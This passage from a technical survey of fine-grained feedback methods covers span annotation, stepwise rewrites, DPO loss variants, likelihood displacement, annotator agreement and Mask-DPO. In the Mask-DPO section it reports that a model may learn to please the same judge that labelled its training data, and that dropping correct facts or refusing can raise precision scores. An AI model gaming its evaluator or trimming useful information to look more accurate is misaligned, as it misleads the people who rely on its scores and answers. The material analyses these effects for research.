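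The dataset has 277 answers with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked spans, an average of 4.7 disliked spans per answer. Annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per span. The published total of 115,000 highlighted words works out to about 79 words per span and 415 per answer. If that total is right, annotators often marked whole paragraphs, and their marks are much coarser than those in the translation data.

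Marking and ranking a pair of answers took 455 seconds, compared with 419 seconds for ranking alone. Annotators marked about ten spans and ticked forty reasons per pair, so the extra 36 seconds allowed only 3.5 seconds per span, too little for them to have ranked the answers as usual and then marked them. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people who rank two long answers already have to work out what is good and bad about each. If so, marking mostly records thinking that ranking requires anyway, and the extra time could be larger for short answers that people can rank at a glance.

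Each ranked pair also yields about 9.4 rewrites, for a total of 10.4 preference pairs. By that count, the marks produce preference pairs more than nine times as fast as ranking does, but CH-Wang and colleagues warn that not all pairs are equally useful.

All four annotators judged the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, but hardly ever on the exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard this as real disagreement, because the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault and might well endorse each other's marks. They treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences. Their explanation is plausible but untested. They could have tested it by showing annotators each other's marks and asking whether they agreed.

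### One disliked span at a time

Llama received the question, the document, the marked answer and the annotator's reasons, and had to write a series of complete versions, each fixing exactly one disliked span and keeping roughly the same length. It could change nearby words to keep the text coherent. If an automatic check found that a step had changed too much, Llama had to produce a new series. CH-Wang and colleagues describe the edits as running from left to right, but the prompt follows the spans' ID numbers, which were random, according to an appendix.

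Here is an invented chain for the question "Is this café a good place to work?"

| Version | Text | Complaint behind the next edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The café is quiet, with fast wifi and good food. | Wrong: the café is noisy |
| 1 | The café is noisy, with fast wifi and good food. | Wrong: the wifi is slow |
| 2 | The café is noisy, with slow wifi and good food. | Too generic: the reviewer praised the soup |
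| 3 | The café is noisy, with slow wifi and good soup. | – |

The chain of four versions gives three preference pairs, each preferring a version to the one just before it. As with the corrected bridge date, the words that both versions in a pair share largely cancel under DPO. Training on the second pair therefore mostly raises the probability of "slow" and lowers that of "fast", although every token has a weight of 1. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for nearly identical data records.

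Splitting the rewrite into steps changes less than it might seem. Write g₀ to g₃ for the gradients of the four versions' log-probabilities. At the start of training, every pair has the same factor of 0.5, so the three updates add up to

0.5β × [(g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + (g₃ − g₂)] = 0.5β × (g₃ − g₀).

Versions 1 and 2 are each chosen once and rejected once, so their contributions cancel. This leaves the same update as a single pair of the original answer and the full rewrite. The two approaches differ only later in training, because each step in the chain has its own factor, so training can put less weight on an edit the model has learned and more on the others.

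### Likelihood displacement

CH-Wang and colleagues found that training with DPO on the stepwise pairs could make the model degenerate catastrophically. They cite likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability along with the rejected one, as one known way for DPO to fail on very similar pairs, but they report no measurements to confirm that it was the cause here.

The displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, but it can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this in *Unintentional Unalignment* when they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of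 "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

This can happen because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and has another vector for every token. A token's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. In the made-up example below, the first number measures how negative a word is and the second measures how common it is as a short reply. "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (3, 0), so the direction of the update is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1).

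| Token | Vector | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

The loss improves because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 2, but "Yes" has gained the most. An edit from "fast" to "slow" is similar, since the two words share a context and tend to appear in the same places.

The same problem can occur with longer answers. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. The training instead lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

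Similar wording is an unreliable warning sign, however. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, by edit distance and trained models on different parts of the range. The chosen responses became more probable in almost every case, including for the most similar pairs. A better predictor was the CHES score, which uses the model's hidden vectors:

CHES = C · R − C · C,

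where C is the sum of the hidden vectors over the chosen response and R is the same sum for the rejected one. The higher the score of the training pairs, the more the chosen responses lost. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies blame similar pairs but measure similarity in different ways.

The edit-distance result may not apply to chains of rewrites, because UltraFeedback pairs are separately written answers that rarely differ in just one passage. The CHES score suggests a more specific risk, because it tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one. This is because the hidden vectors of different responses nearly always have a positive dot product. Edits that cut wordy or repetitive spans may therefore be riskier than edits that replace a word. The instruction to keep the length steady could have reduced this risk.

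### Losses for nearly identical pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO and three alternative losses, and used separate validation data to pick the best one for each kind of pair. In the formulas below, c and r are β times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

- DPO-Positive: L = −log σ(c − r − λ · max(0, −c))
- APO-zero: L = −σ(c) + σ(r)
- APO-down: L = σ(c) − σ(c − r)

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model. Ordinary DPO gives the same loss when the chosen and rejected log-ratios are +10 and −10 as when they are −5 and −25. With β at 0.1 and λ at 5, the DPO-Positive loss is 0.13 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), the original experiments used values of λ from 5 to 500. Cho, Oh and colleagues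 (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the penalty only discourages a fall in the chosen response's probability, so training can still keep reducing the loss by making the rejected response ever less probable, without raising the chosen one.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other two losses. APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down aims to lower both, but the rejected one by more. It is meant for models that already write better answers than the chosen ones in the dataset.

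The losses also treat unchanged words differently. The table shows the push on each word, as a multiple of β, for a pair of responses that differ in one word. In the last row, the log-ratios have fallen to −20 for the chosen response and −25 for the rejected one.

| Loss | Unchanged word before the edit | Replaced word | New word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO or DPO-Positive, start | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
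| APO-zero, start | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| APO-down, start | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| APO-down, later | −0.105 | −0.235 | +0.13 |

APO-down was the best loss for every kind of pair made from rewrites, while DPO was best for ordinary ranked pairs. At first, APO-down lowered the probability of the unchanged words as strongly as that of the faulty one, so its signal was not confined to the edit. It began to favour the new word only after the whole answer had become less probable.

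That choice is surprising given D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results. They had GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to 32,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the Llama model on the resulting pairs. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, APO-zero raised the score by 2.9 points, averaged over the training run, while APO-down lowered it by 5.2.

This may be because different models did the rewriting. GPT-4-turbo was stronger than Llama, so its revisions were probably better than anything Llama would write. In the 2025 study, Llama revised its own answers, and only the last version in each chain was free of disliked spans. Of the 1,303 chosen versions, 1,026 still contained at least one. A loss that doesn't treat the chosen response as a target suits such data.

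### What the ratings support

Before training on any of the rewritten pairs, CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 277 final versions. They then compared seven models on new questions. Four people made 263 comparisons between answers to 40 questions, and a judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions. The results are Elo ratings, which predict how often one model beats another. The 95% confidence intervals are for the difference from the model trained on all stepwise edits.

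| Training | Human Elo | Difference | GPT-4 Elo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Fine-tuning on final versions | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ranked pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edit only | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Original against full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
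| Stepwise edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | – | 1629 | – |

Stepwise edits beat ranked pairs by 169 points with human judges, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The interval barely excludes zero and corresponds to win rates from 51% to 81%. The difference was larger and much clearer with GPT-4 as the judge.

Neither set of judges showed a clear preference between stepwise edits and full rewrites. The human ratings differ by 22 points, equivalent to a 53% win rate, and the intervals for both sets of judges include zero. This comparison comes closest to testing whether a more localised signal helps, because the two conditions share the same marks and final text. A full rewrite would also take less compute, since the model could make all the changes at once.

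CH-Wang and colleagues say that even pairs from first edits outperform ranked pairs, but the 60-point difference has no interval of its own and the two models' intervals overlap heavily. The GPT-4 judge placed first edits clearly below stepwise edits, and a random 277 of the stepwise pairs did almost as well as all 1,303. Drawing pairs from all stages of the rewriting therefore seems to matter more than having many of them. One reason may be that the chosen answer still has most of its faults after a first edit.

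Fine-tuning on the final versions alone did not improve the model, whereas imitating good text accounted for much of the improvement in the translation experiments. The model apparently needed to see the better version alongside the worse one. The study doesn't report error rates or answer lengths, so it is unclear whether the preferred models were more accurate or gave longer or shorter answers.

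### Were the human marks necessary?

CH-Wang and colleagues say they have not yet tested having Llama criticise and rewrite its own answers without human marks. That test would show whether people contributed anything beyond a prompt to revise. They also did not test marks without reasons, which would show whether the location of a fault is enough.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that rewriting can work without any human marks, at least with a stronger reviser. At the best point in training, GPT-4-turbo's revisions raised the MixEval-Hard score by 7.65 points, against 4.65 for pairs of Llama's own answers that GPT-4-turbo had ranked. The ranked pairs did better on AlpacaEval 2.0. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch, training with APO-zero, the same loss used for the revisions, lowered the MixEval-Hard score by 1.7 points even at the best point. Small edits thus seem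 to make better training data than independent answers from the same strong model.

An 8-billion-parameter model revising its own work may depend more on guidance. In the HSA-DPO experiments on image descriptions, rewriting helped far less when the rewriting model was not given the locations of the errors. Another model had marked those errors, so the result supports marking but not specifically human marking.

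The model trained on ranked pairs also skipped the initial fine-tuning on final versions, which further weakens the comparison. That stage barely changed the rating on its own (1383 before, 1377 after), so skipping it probably explains little of the 169-point difference. The fine-tuning could still have prepared the other models for preference training, as fine-tuning on corrections may have done in OPA-DPO.

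Training always treats the later version as better, but CH-Wang and colleagues note that an intermediate version may be inconsistent in style or purpose and so worse than the one before it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) also points out that standard preference data usually pairs two independent samples from the reference model, whereas when a user edits an answer, only one of the two texts comes from that model.

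### Related work in 2026

No direct follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and nobody has reported the full procedure on a model larger than 8 billion parameters. Other projects have tested parts of the idea.

Fodeh and colleagues studied DPO on pairs of data records that differ in only a few fields. To keep the correct fields from losing probability, they added a term that raises the probability of any chosen token when it is below 0.87. When they lowered this threshold to 0.25, so that the term protected far fewer tokens, the average F1 score fell by 18.3 points on one dataset and 4.3 on another. This is good evidence that the chosen text needs some protection when the two texts in a pair are nearly identical. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) similarly argues for training differently on hard-to-separate pairs instead of discarding them. *Text2Grad* keeps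 the written feedback but skips the rewriting. It matches each phrase of a critique to the words it concerns and turns the phrase into a reward for those words.

The clearest test of localised edits is in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which uses no human marks or preference pairs. The goal was to make Qwen3-32B obey instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese. A script or another model finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible, usually one or two tokens. Qwen then continues from the corrected text until the next violation. This avoids a weakness of the chains above, where the text after an edit was written to follow the old wording.

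Training only on the replaced tokens raised compliance from 13% to 87%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrected texts, with every token as a target, reached 40.3%. The difference comes from how training used the data, though part of it may reflect the strength of the signal, because one or two corrected tokens count for very little in a loss averaged over a long text. Training only on the replaced tokens also lowered the score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 61% to 57%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it unchanged.

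## What span marks cost and how far annotators agree

In the rewrite study, marking added little time to ranking two long answers, but annotators rarely marked the same words. Other studies compare marking more directly with different kinds of feedback, and several recent datasets report how often annotators agree.

### Marking, correcting, rating and ranking

In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, most of them translation students, checked English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. Each person marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two tasks for 100 more. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one.

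The researchers then trained the translation model on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. For the marked sentences, training raised the probability of unmarked words and lowered that of marked words, weighting both equally. In the table, the edit rate measures how much a translation must change to match a human one, so lower is better. BLEU measures word overlap with the human translation, so higher is better.

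| Training data | Edit rate | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 |
| All marks | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from the marks | 57.6 | 24.5 |

Collecting all the marks takes about as long as collecting a fifth of the corrections, so marks improved the model more for the time people spent. The gains were small, though, and little of the benefit came from knowing where the errors were. When Kreutzer and colleagues gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked, edit rate still improved by 1.0 points, instead of 1.2. A quick rating of each sentence might therefore have worked nearly as well.

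In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark each translation error as major or minor and then rate the whole segment from 0 to 100. This took about 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM, in which annotators also record the type of each error. The researchers had no times for rating alone. An independent set of MQM scores agreed slightly better with the ratings than with scores calculated from the same annotators' marks, so annotators seem to notice problems they don't mark.

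The best comparison with ranking is still QA-Feedback, where annotators took as long to mark and correct one answer as to rank four. None of these studies timed all four tasks on the same text.

### Asking for more detail can backfire

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested detailed feedback on about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for how well they suited a prompt. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, then combined these into a rating. The direct model predicted held-out ratings better when trained on the same number of images. Its advantage was larger at a fixed budget, assuming each extra attribute costs as much to collect as a rating.

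The attribute scores came from AI models, so they may not match the scores people would have given. The scores also applied to whole images rather than to marked places in them. The study is therefore better evidence about choosing the right questions than about span marks.

A second experiment supports that reading. Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a score calculated from three known attributes. Detailed feedback on those three beat the overall score, but feedback on other attributes did much worse. Span marks avoid part of this problem because annotators can mark whatever bothers them without a list of attributes.

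When people compared pairs of images, an overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, while the eight questions about image quality took 186 seconds in total. For "disturbing" and "funny", more than 80% of the answers were "unsure", so much of the extra time produced very little information.

### How to measure agreement on a span

Suppose a 20-token answer contains a wrong date. One annotator marks "in 1987" and another marks "1987". If each word is one token, the usual measures of agreement give very different results.

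| Measure | Calculation | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | The spans differ | 0 |
| Any overlap | The spans share at least one character | 1 |
| Intersection over union (IoU), tokens | 1 shared / 2 marked by either person | 0.50 |
| F1, tokens | 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| F1, characters | 2 × 4 / (7 + 4) | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa, tokens | (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) | 0.64 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The annotators treat 19 of the 20 tokens the same way, which is 95% raw agreement, but two people who marked 10% and 5% of the tokens at random would agree on 86% on average. This gives a kappa of 0.64. With the same marks in a 200-token answer, raw agreement would rise to 99.5%, but kappa would rise only to 0.66.

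Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, point out that kappa needs a fixed list of items to judge, whereas annotators choose how many spans to mark and where. Treating each token as an item provides such a list, but it counts one five-word error as five separate judgements. The paper therefore also uses gamma, which pairs up the annotators' spans, gives some credit for near misses and corrects for chance.

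*REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) sets IoU to 1 when neither side marks anything in a text. If two annotators agree that half the answers have no errors and average an IoU of only 0.5 on the rest, their overall average would therefore be 0.75.

### Agreement in recent datasets

For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark each of 20,000 answers about images. On the part of the data that a model had helped select, the average IoU between annotators was 0.42, or 0.31 if the error type also had to match. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports a character F1 of 0.43 between annotators on recent machine translations, equivalent to an IoU of roughly 0.27. Agreement was higher for major errors than for minor ones.

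Other projects report much higher agreement. Three annotators with master's degrees reached an IoU of 0.77 in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), which covers answers to factual questions in several languages. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, reports 0.83, but its second person reviewed marks that an expert had already made, and reviewers may leave a doubtful boundary where it is.

Annotators agree more often on whether an answer contains an error than on where the error is. For RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers based on supplied documents, *When Models Lie, We Learn* cites 91.8% consistency on whole responses and 78.8% on spans.

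Marking habits also differ between projects. Huang and Lane (2026) pooled six datasets of human marks in *SHAM-Bench*. The marked share of summary text ranged from 3% in one dataset to 47% in another, which they attribute partly to different instructions and partly to different models. A detector trained on RAGTruth reached an F1 of 0.84 on RAGTruth's own summaries but 0.47 on the pooled summaries. Some of that drop probably reflects harder or unfamiliar text, but a model trained on one project's marks is also likely to learn that project's marking habits.

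### Sources of disagreement and their effect on training

Annotators can agree that an answer contains something invented but disagree about which characters to mark. One answer in Mickus and colleagues' data describes a black sheep grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators judged that the answer invented something. The instructions were to mark the fewest characters that would need to change, but one annotator marked all 168, another marked 111 in two spans, and the third marked 90 in four.

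Small boundary differences probably do little harm, since stray penalties on a word like "in" should largely cancel over many examples. These differences would not affect training that works on whole sentences. Very wide marks are worse, because they penalise true claims along with the false one.

Kocmi and colleagues tested whether annotators were paying attention by replacing part of some translations with random words. Annotators marked the nonsense only 56% of the time under the new scheme, compared with 76% under MQM. Yet under the new scheme they rated the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, so they must often have noticed the nonsense without marking it. Annotators also marked different numbers of errors on the same translations, from 0.45 to 3.37 per segment depending on the group.

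The harm from a missed error depends on how the training method treats unmarked text. Fine-grained DPO in the M-HalDetect project treats it as accurate, so the model is trained to imitate the error. With RLHF-V's corrected pairs, the missed error appears in both responses and largely cancels, so the model learns neither to avoid it nor to repeat it.

In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, people left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking, but only 0.3% unchanged when correcting. Much of the difference came from people editing translations that were already adequate. Marks can also reflect taste. Annotators with opposite tastes push the model in opposite directions and mostly waste effort, but if a small group shares a taste, the model learns it as though it were a rule.

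Disagreement about whether a span is accurate does the most harm to a method that rewards accurate spans and penalises false ones, because a mistaken label reverses the direction of the update. Annotators can also disagree about whether an answer is supported at all, before they mark any spans. On that question, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which deliberately selected suspicious answers, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports 0.59 on real conversations.

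Checking a reference first seems to help annotators agree. Those required to do so in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.81, although they answered different questions, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. *SpanUQ* (2026) separates disagreement about facts from disagreement about span boundaries more clearly, because its annotators judged spans that were already highlighted. They had to cite an outside source for each verdict.

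### Is variation information or noise?

CH-Wang and colleagues treated variation as information. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition on finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages, did so in part. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes two versions of the competition's labels, one that kept any span marked by at least one annotator and one that required more than half of them. The competition also scored how well a system's confidence matched the share of annotators who marked each character, according to *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025).

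The same share could serve as a token weight. If three of four annotators mark "1957", it would get a weight of 0.75.

One way to test the two views is to have the same person annotate the same sentence twice. If differences between people reflect stable preferences, each person should agree with themselves. Kreutzer and colleagues repeated some sentences and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another score that corrects for chance. They applied it to the share of words marked in a sentence, not their position. For marking, alpha was 0.20 between people and 0.52 for the same person, so there were real differences between people, but each person was also quite inconsistent. Correcting was more consistent, with an alpha of 0.54 between people and 0.82 for the same person.

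Annotators look even less consistent over a longer gap. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work two months later, only 29% of the marked errors overlapped with an earlier mark by the same person. Marks this inconsistent are hard to treat as evidence of a preference.

Even if variation between annotators is noise, keeping only the marks that a majority agree on would miss many real errors. Suppose three annotators work independently and each has a 56% chance of marking an obvious error, as in the attention test. A majority will mark it only 59% of the time, while at least one will mark it 91% of the time.

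Keeping every mark means keeping some wrong ones. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 marks by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. They judged 49 correct, 17 correct except for the type of error, 4 partly correct, 31 wrong and 7 undecidable. If only the location matters for training, about two-thirds of the marks were at least partly usable.

It is probably more sensible to use the extra marks as prompts for a second look. A reviewer can settle factual disputes by checking a source, while differences of taste can stay in the data as partial weights. Starting from automatic marks can also help annotators find errors they would otherwise miss. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites a study in which this raised the number of marks per segment from 0.5 to 1.6. It may not save much time, though. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people who revised automatic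 marks took 12% less time for Chinese to English but only 2% less for English to German.

### Errors that have no span

If an answer gives the correct dose of a medicine but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug, annotators have no false words to mark. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators had the same problem with missing words and wrong word order, and asked for a way to mark them. When they could choose between marking and correcting, many switched to correcting such sentences.

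Kocmi and colleagues added a tag for missing content, which helps evaluators, but annotators don't apply it consistently. In the recent translation data, agreement on the tag had an F1 of only 0.20, compared with 0.45 for spans when any overlap counted as a match. Like MQM's marks for omissions, the tag also gives token-level training no tokens to adjust. A separate reward for completeness, as in Fine-Grained RLHF, or a correction that supplies the missing text would be more useful.

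Many hallucination datasets don't try to record omissions, so a model trained on them can learn to say less. Mickus and colleagues, for example, asked whether an answer was true but not whether it covered everything in the image.

Annotators may also disagree about where to mark bad reasoning. For example, a response might say, "Every weekday review calls the café quiet. It is therefore quiet at weekends." The conclusion might be true, but it doesn't follow from the reviews. One annotator might mark "therefore", another "at weekends" and a third the whole second sentence. Penalising "therefore" could teach the model to drop the word but still make the bad inference.

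Judging whole steps avoids disagreement over which words to mark. In *GRACE* (2026), annotators labelled each step of a model's reasoning as faithful to its source text or not, and reached a kappa of 0.82. The researchers had picked difficult cases on which AI judges disagreed, but before labelling, the annotators removed any they considered unsuitable. Ordinary kappa also works without adjustment for spans, because all annotators judge the same list of steps.

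Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, object that free-form answers often have no clear division into steps. They had four AI models mark faulty fragments in mathematical solutions and averaged the marks, giving more weight to the more reliable models. Against labels from two stronger models on one set of problems, the four models scored between 44 and 71 out of 100 on token F1. Some of the disagreement must come from errors the weaker models missed, but it can also be hard to say which words made an answer wrong, even in mathematics, where the final answer is plainly right or wrong.

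## Mask-DPO: leaving out sentences that would teach the wrong lesson (2025)

Labelling whole sentences avoids most disputes over where an error begins and ends, and a trained model can do the labelling. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such labels to choose which sentences in a preference pair DPO should learn from. The models answered factual questions from memory, with no document in the prompt.

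### Which sentences stay in the loss

Long answers usually mix true and false statements. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), annotators split ChatGPT's biographies into single facts, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. Whole answers must be mixed even more often. DPO therefore tends to make some false sentences in the better answer of a pair more probable and some true sentences in the worse answer less probable.

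Mask-DPO gives those sentences a weight of 0. The loss is −log σ(m), with

m = β × (sum of log-ratios of true sentences in the chosen response − sum of log-ratios of false sentences in the rejected response).

Suppose two answers each describe the Golden Gate Bridge in three sentences, with two true sentences in one answer and one in the other. The last two columns give the push on each token at the start of training, as a multiple of β.

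| Answer | Sentence | True? | Ordinary DPO | Mask-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | The bridge opened in 1937. | Yes | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Chosen | It crosses a strait. | Yes | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Chosen | It is grey. | No | +0.5 | 0 |
| Rejected | The bridge opened in 1957. | No | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rejected | It is orange. | Yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rejected | It has four towers. | No | −0.5 | −0.5 |

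Ordinary DPO teaches the model that the bridge is grey and not orange. The mask removes both lessons.

Mask-DPO also handles sentences that both answers share differently. If both answers began with the false sentence "The bridge opened in 1957.", the two copies would cancel under ordinary DPO, and the model would learn nothing about the error. Mask-DPO ignores the copy in the chosen answer and penalises the one in the rejected answer. It can therefore correct a mistake that the model makes in every answer, much like M-HalDetect's unpaired span losses.

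A wrong label does limited harm. In a given pair, it either masks a useful sentence or leaves in one that ordinary DPO would have used anyway. It never reverses the direction in which training shifts a sentence's probability, as it would in M-HalDetect's fine-grained DPO.

But a masked sentence still serves as context for the text after it, which is also a drawback of M-HalDetect. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) criticises Mask-DPO for this, because the choice of context had a large effect in that paper's experiments on image descriptions. Training with Annotations, the translation method, avoids the problem by ignoring everything after the first error.

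### A model in place of annotators

The labels come from ANAH-v2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained to check one sentence at a time against a reference document. The model first identifies whether the sentence makes a checkable claim. If it does, the model extracts the relevant part of the document and then labels the sentence as correct, contradicted or unverifiable.

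People contributed only at the start, by revising GPT-4's draft labels for about 12,000 sentences in *ANAH* (2024), though they tended to leave the drafts unchanged. Gu and colleagues trained a first annotator model on these labels, used it to label answers from 13 more models, and retrained it on the larger set. They then repeated the process with new topics, reaching about 822,000 labelled sentences. They chose each new label by majority vote over several attempts. The annotator's accuracy on held-out sentences rose from 84.9% to 89.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4.

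To build preference pairs for Mask-DPO, Gu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of 8,046 questions 32 times. ANAH-v2 labelled every sentence as true or false. For each question, the answer with the highest share of true sentences became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected answer. They discarded pairs in which the chosen answer had no true sentence or the rejected answer had no false one, because the mask would have removed every sentence in that answer from the loss.

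Two labelling rules affect what the model learns. A sentence with no checkable fact counts as true, so a closing pleasantry raises an answer's score and becomes a positive example. A claim that ANAH-v2 can't verify from the document counts as false, even if it is correct.

### Results with two judges

The main test used 177 questions on topics absent from the training data. Gu and colleagues evaluated the answers sentence by sentence with ANAH-v2. As a second measure, they used FActScore, which splits an answer into single facts and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. FactTune, an earlier method, also uses ordinary DPO but ranks whole answers by FActScore.

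| Model | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | Supported facts (FActScore) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.44% | 21.92% |
| 8B with FactTune | 56.83% | 22.67% |
| 8B with ordinary DPO | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| 8B with Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |

The main reported gain is 28.3 points, from 49.19% to 77.53%, as scored by ANAH-v2. Ordinary DPO accounts for 19.3 of these points and the mask for the other 9.1. However, ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the model may have learned to produce answers that ANAH-v2 scores highly. Under FActScore, the total gain is only 6.1 points, of which the mask contributes 2.1. The mask accounts for about a third of the gain with either judge, which suggests that its benefit is real but much smaller than the main result implies. The scores for ordinary DPO and Mask-DPO are averages over five repetitions, while those for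 the two original Llama models come from a single run. None of the scores has a confidence interval.

Comparing FactTune with the ordinary DPO run gives an idea of how much the choice of judge matters. They differ mainly in that FactTune uses FActScore instead of ANAH-v2 to choose the preference pairs. The DPO run scored 11.6 points higher than FactTune when ANAH-v2 was the judge, but only 0.8 points higher when FActScore was.

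Mask-DPO beat ordinary DPO without making the model say less. The published totals work out to 3.1 true and 0.9 false sentences per answer with the mask, compared with 2.5 true and 1.2 false without it. But FActScore counted about the same number of facts in both sets of answers, 24.5 with the mask and 24.7 without, so some of the additional "true" sentences may contain no facts.

Mask-DPO had mixed effects on other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.9% to 86.2%, but accuracy on the harder MATH set fell from 52.7% to 47.7%. Two programming scores fell by one to two points.

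### Shorter biographies

Gu and colleagues also tested the model on 183 requests for biographies, a kind of question absent from its training. The table gives the average number of facts per answer.

| Model | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| 8B with FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
| 8B with Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |
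| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47% |

Mask-DPO halved the number of wrong facts but also removed 28% of the correct ones. By FActScore it nearly matches the 70-billion-parameter model, which gives almost twice as many correct facts. FactTune scores only 1.4 points lower and keeps nearly all the original model's correct facts. There is no result for DPO without the mask, so the mask's own effect on biographies is unknown.

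The trained model kept about 2.6 more correct facts than if the original biographies had been cut at random to the same total of 27.4 facts, which would leave about 9.5 correct and 17.9 wrong. But Min, Krishna and colleagues found that errors become more common towards the end of a biography, so stopping sooner would also keep more correct facts than random cutting. A fairer control would be the early stopping that Lee used for image descriptions, set to keep as many correct facts as the trained model did.

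FActScore can't detect this problem because it measures precision, not recall. Min, Krishna and colleagues warn that a model can score higher by including fewer facts or refusing to answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes training on FActScore as favouring precision and often reducing recall.

An example from Gu and colleagues' paper shows the loss of detail. The original model's answer to a question about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, included the fact that it is carved from greenstone. The trained model's answer left this out and said that the pendant's exact purpose is not well documented, although the reference document calls it a fertility symbol. It ended with "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!", which contains no factual claim to check.

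### Where the answers came from

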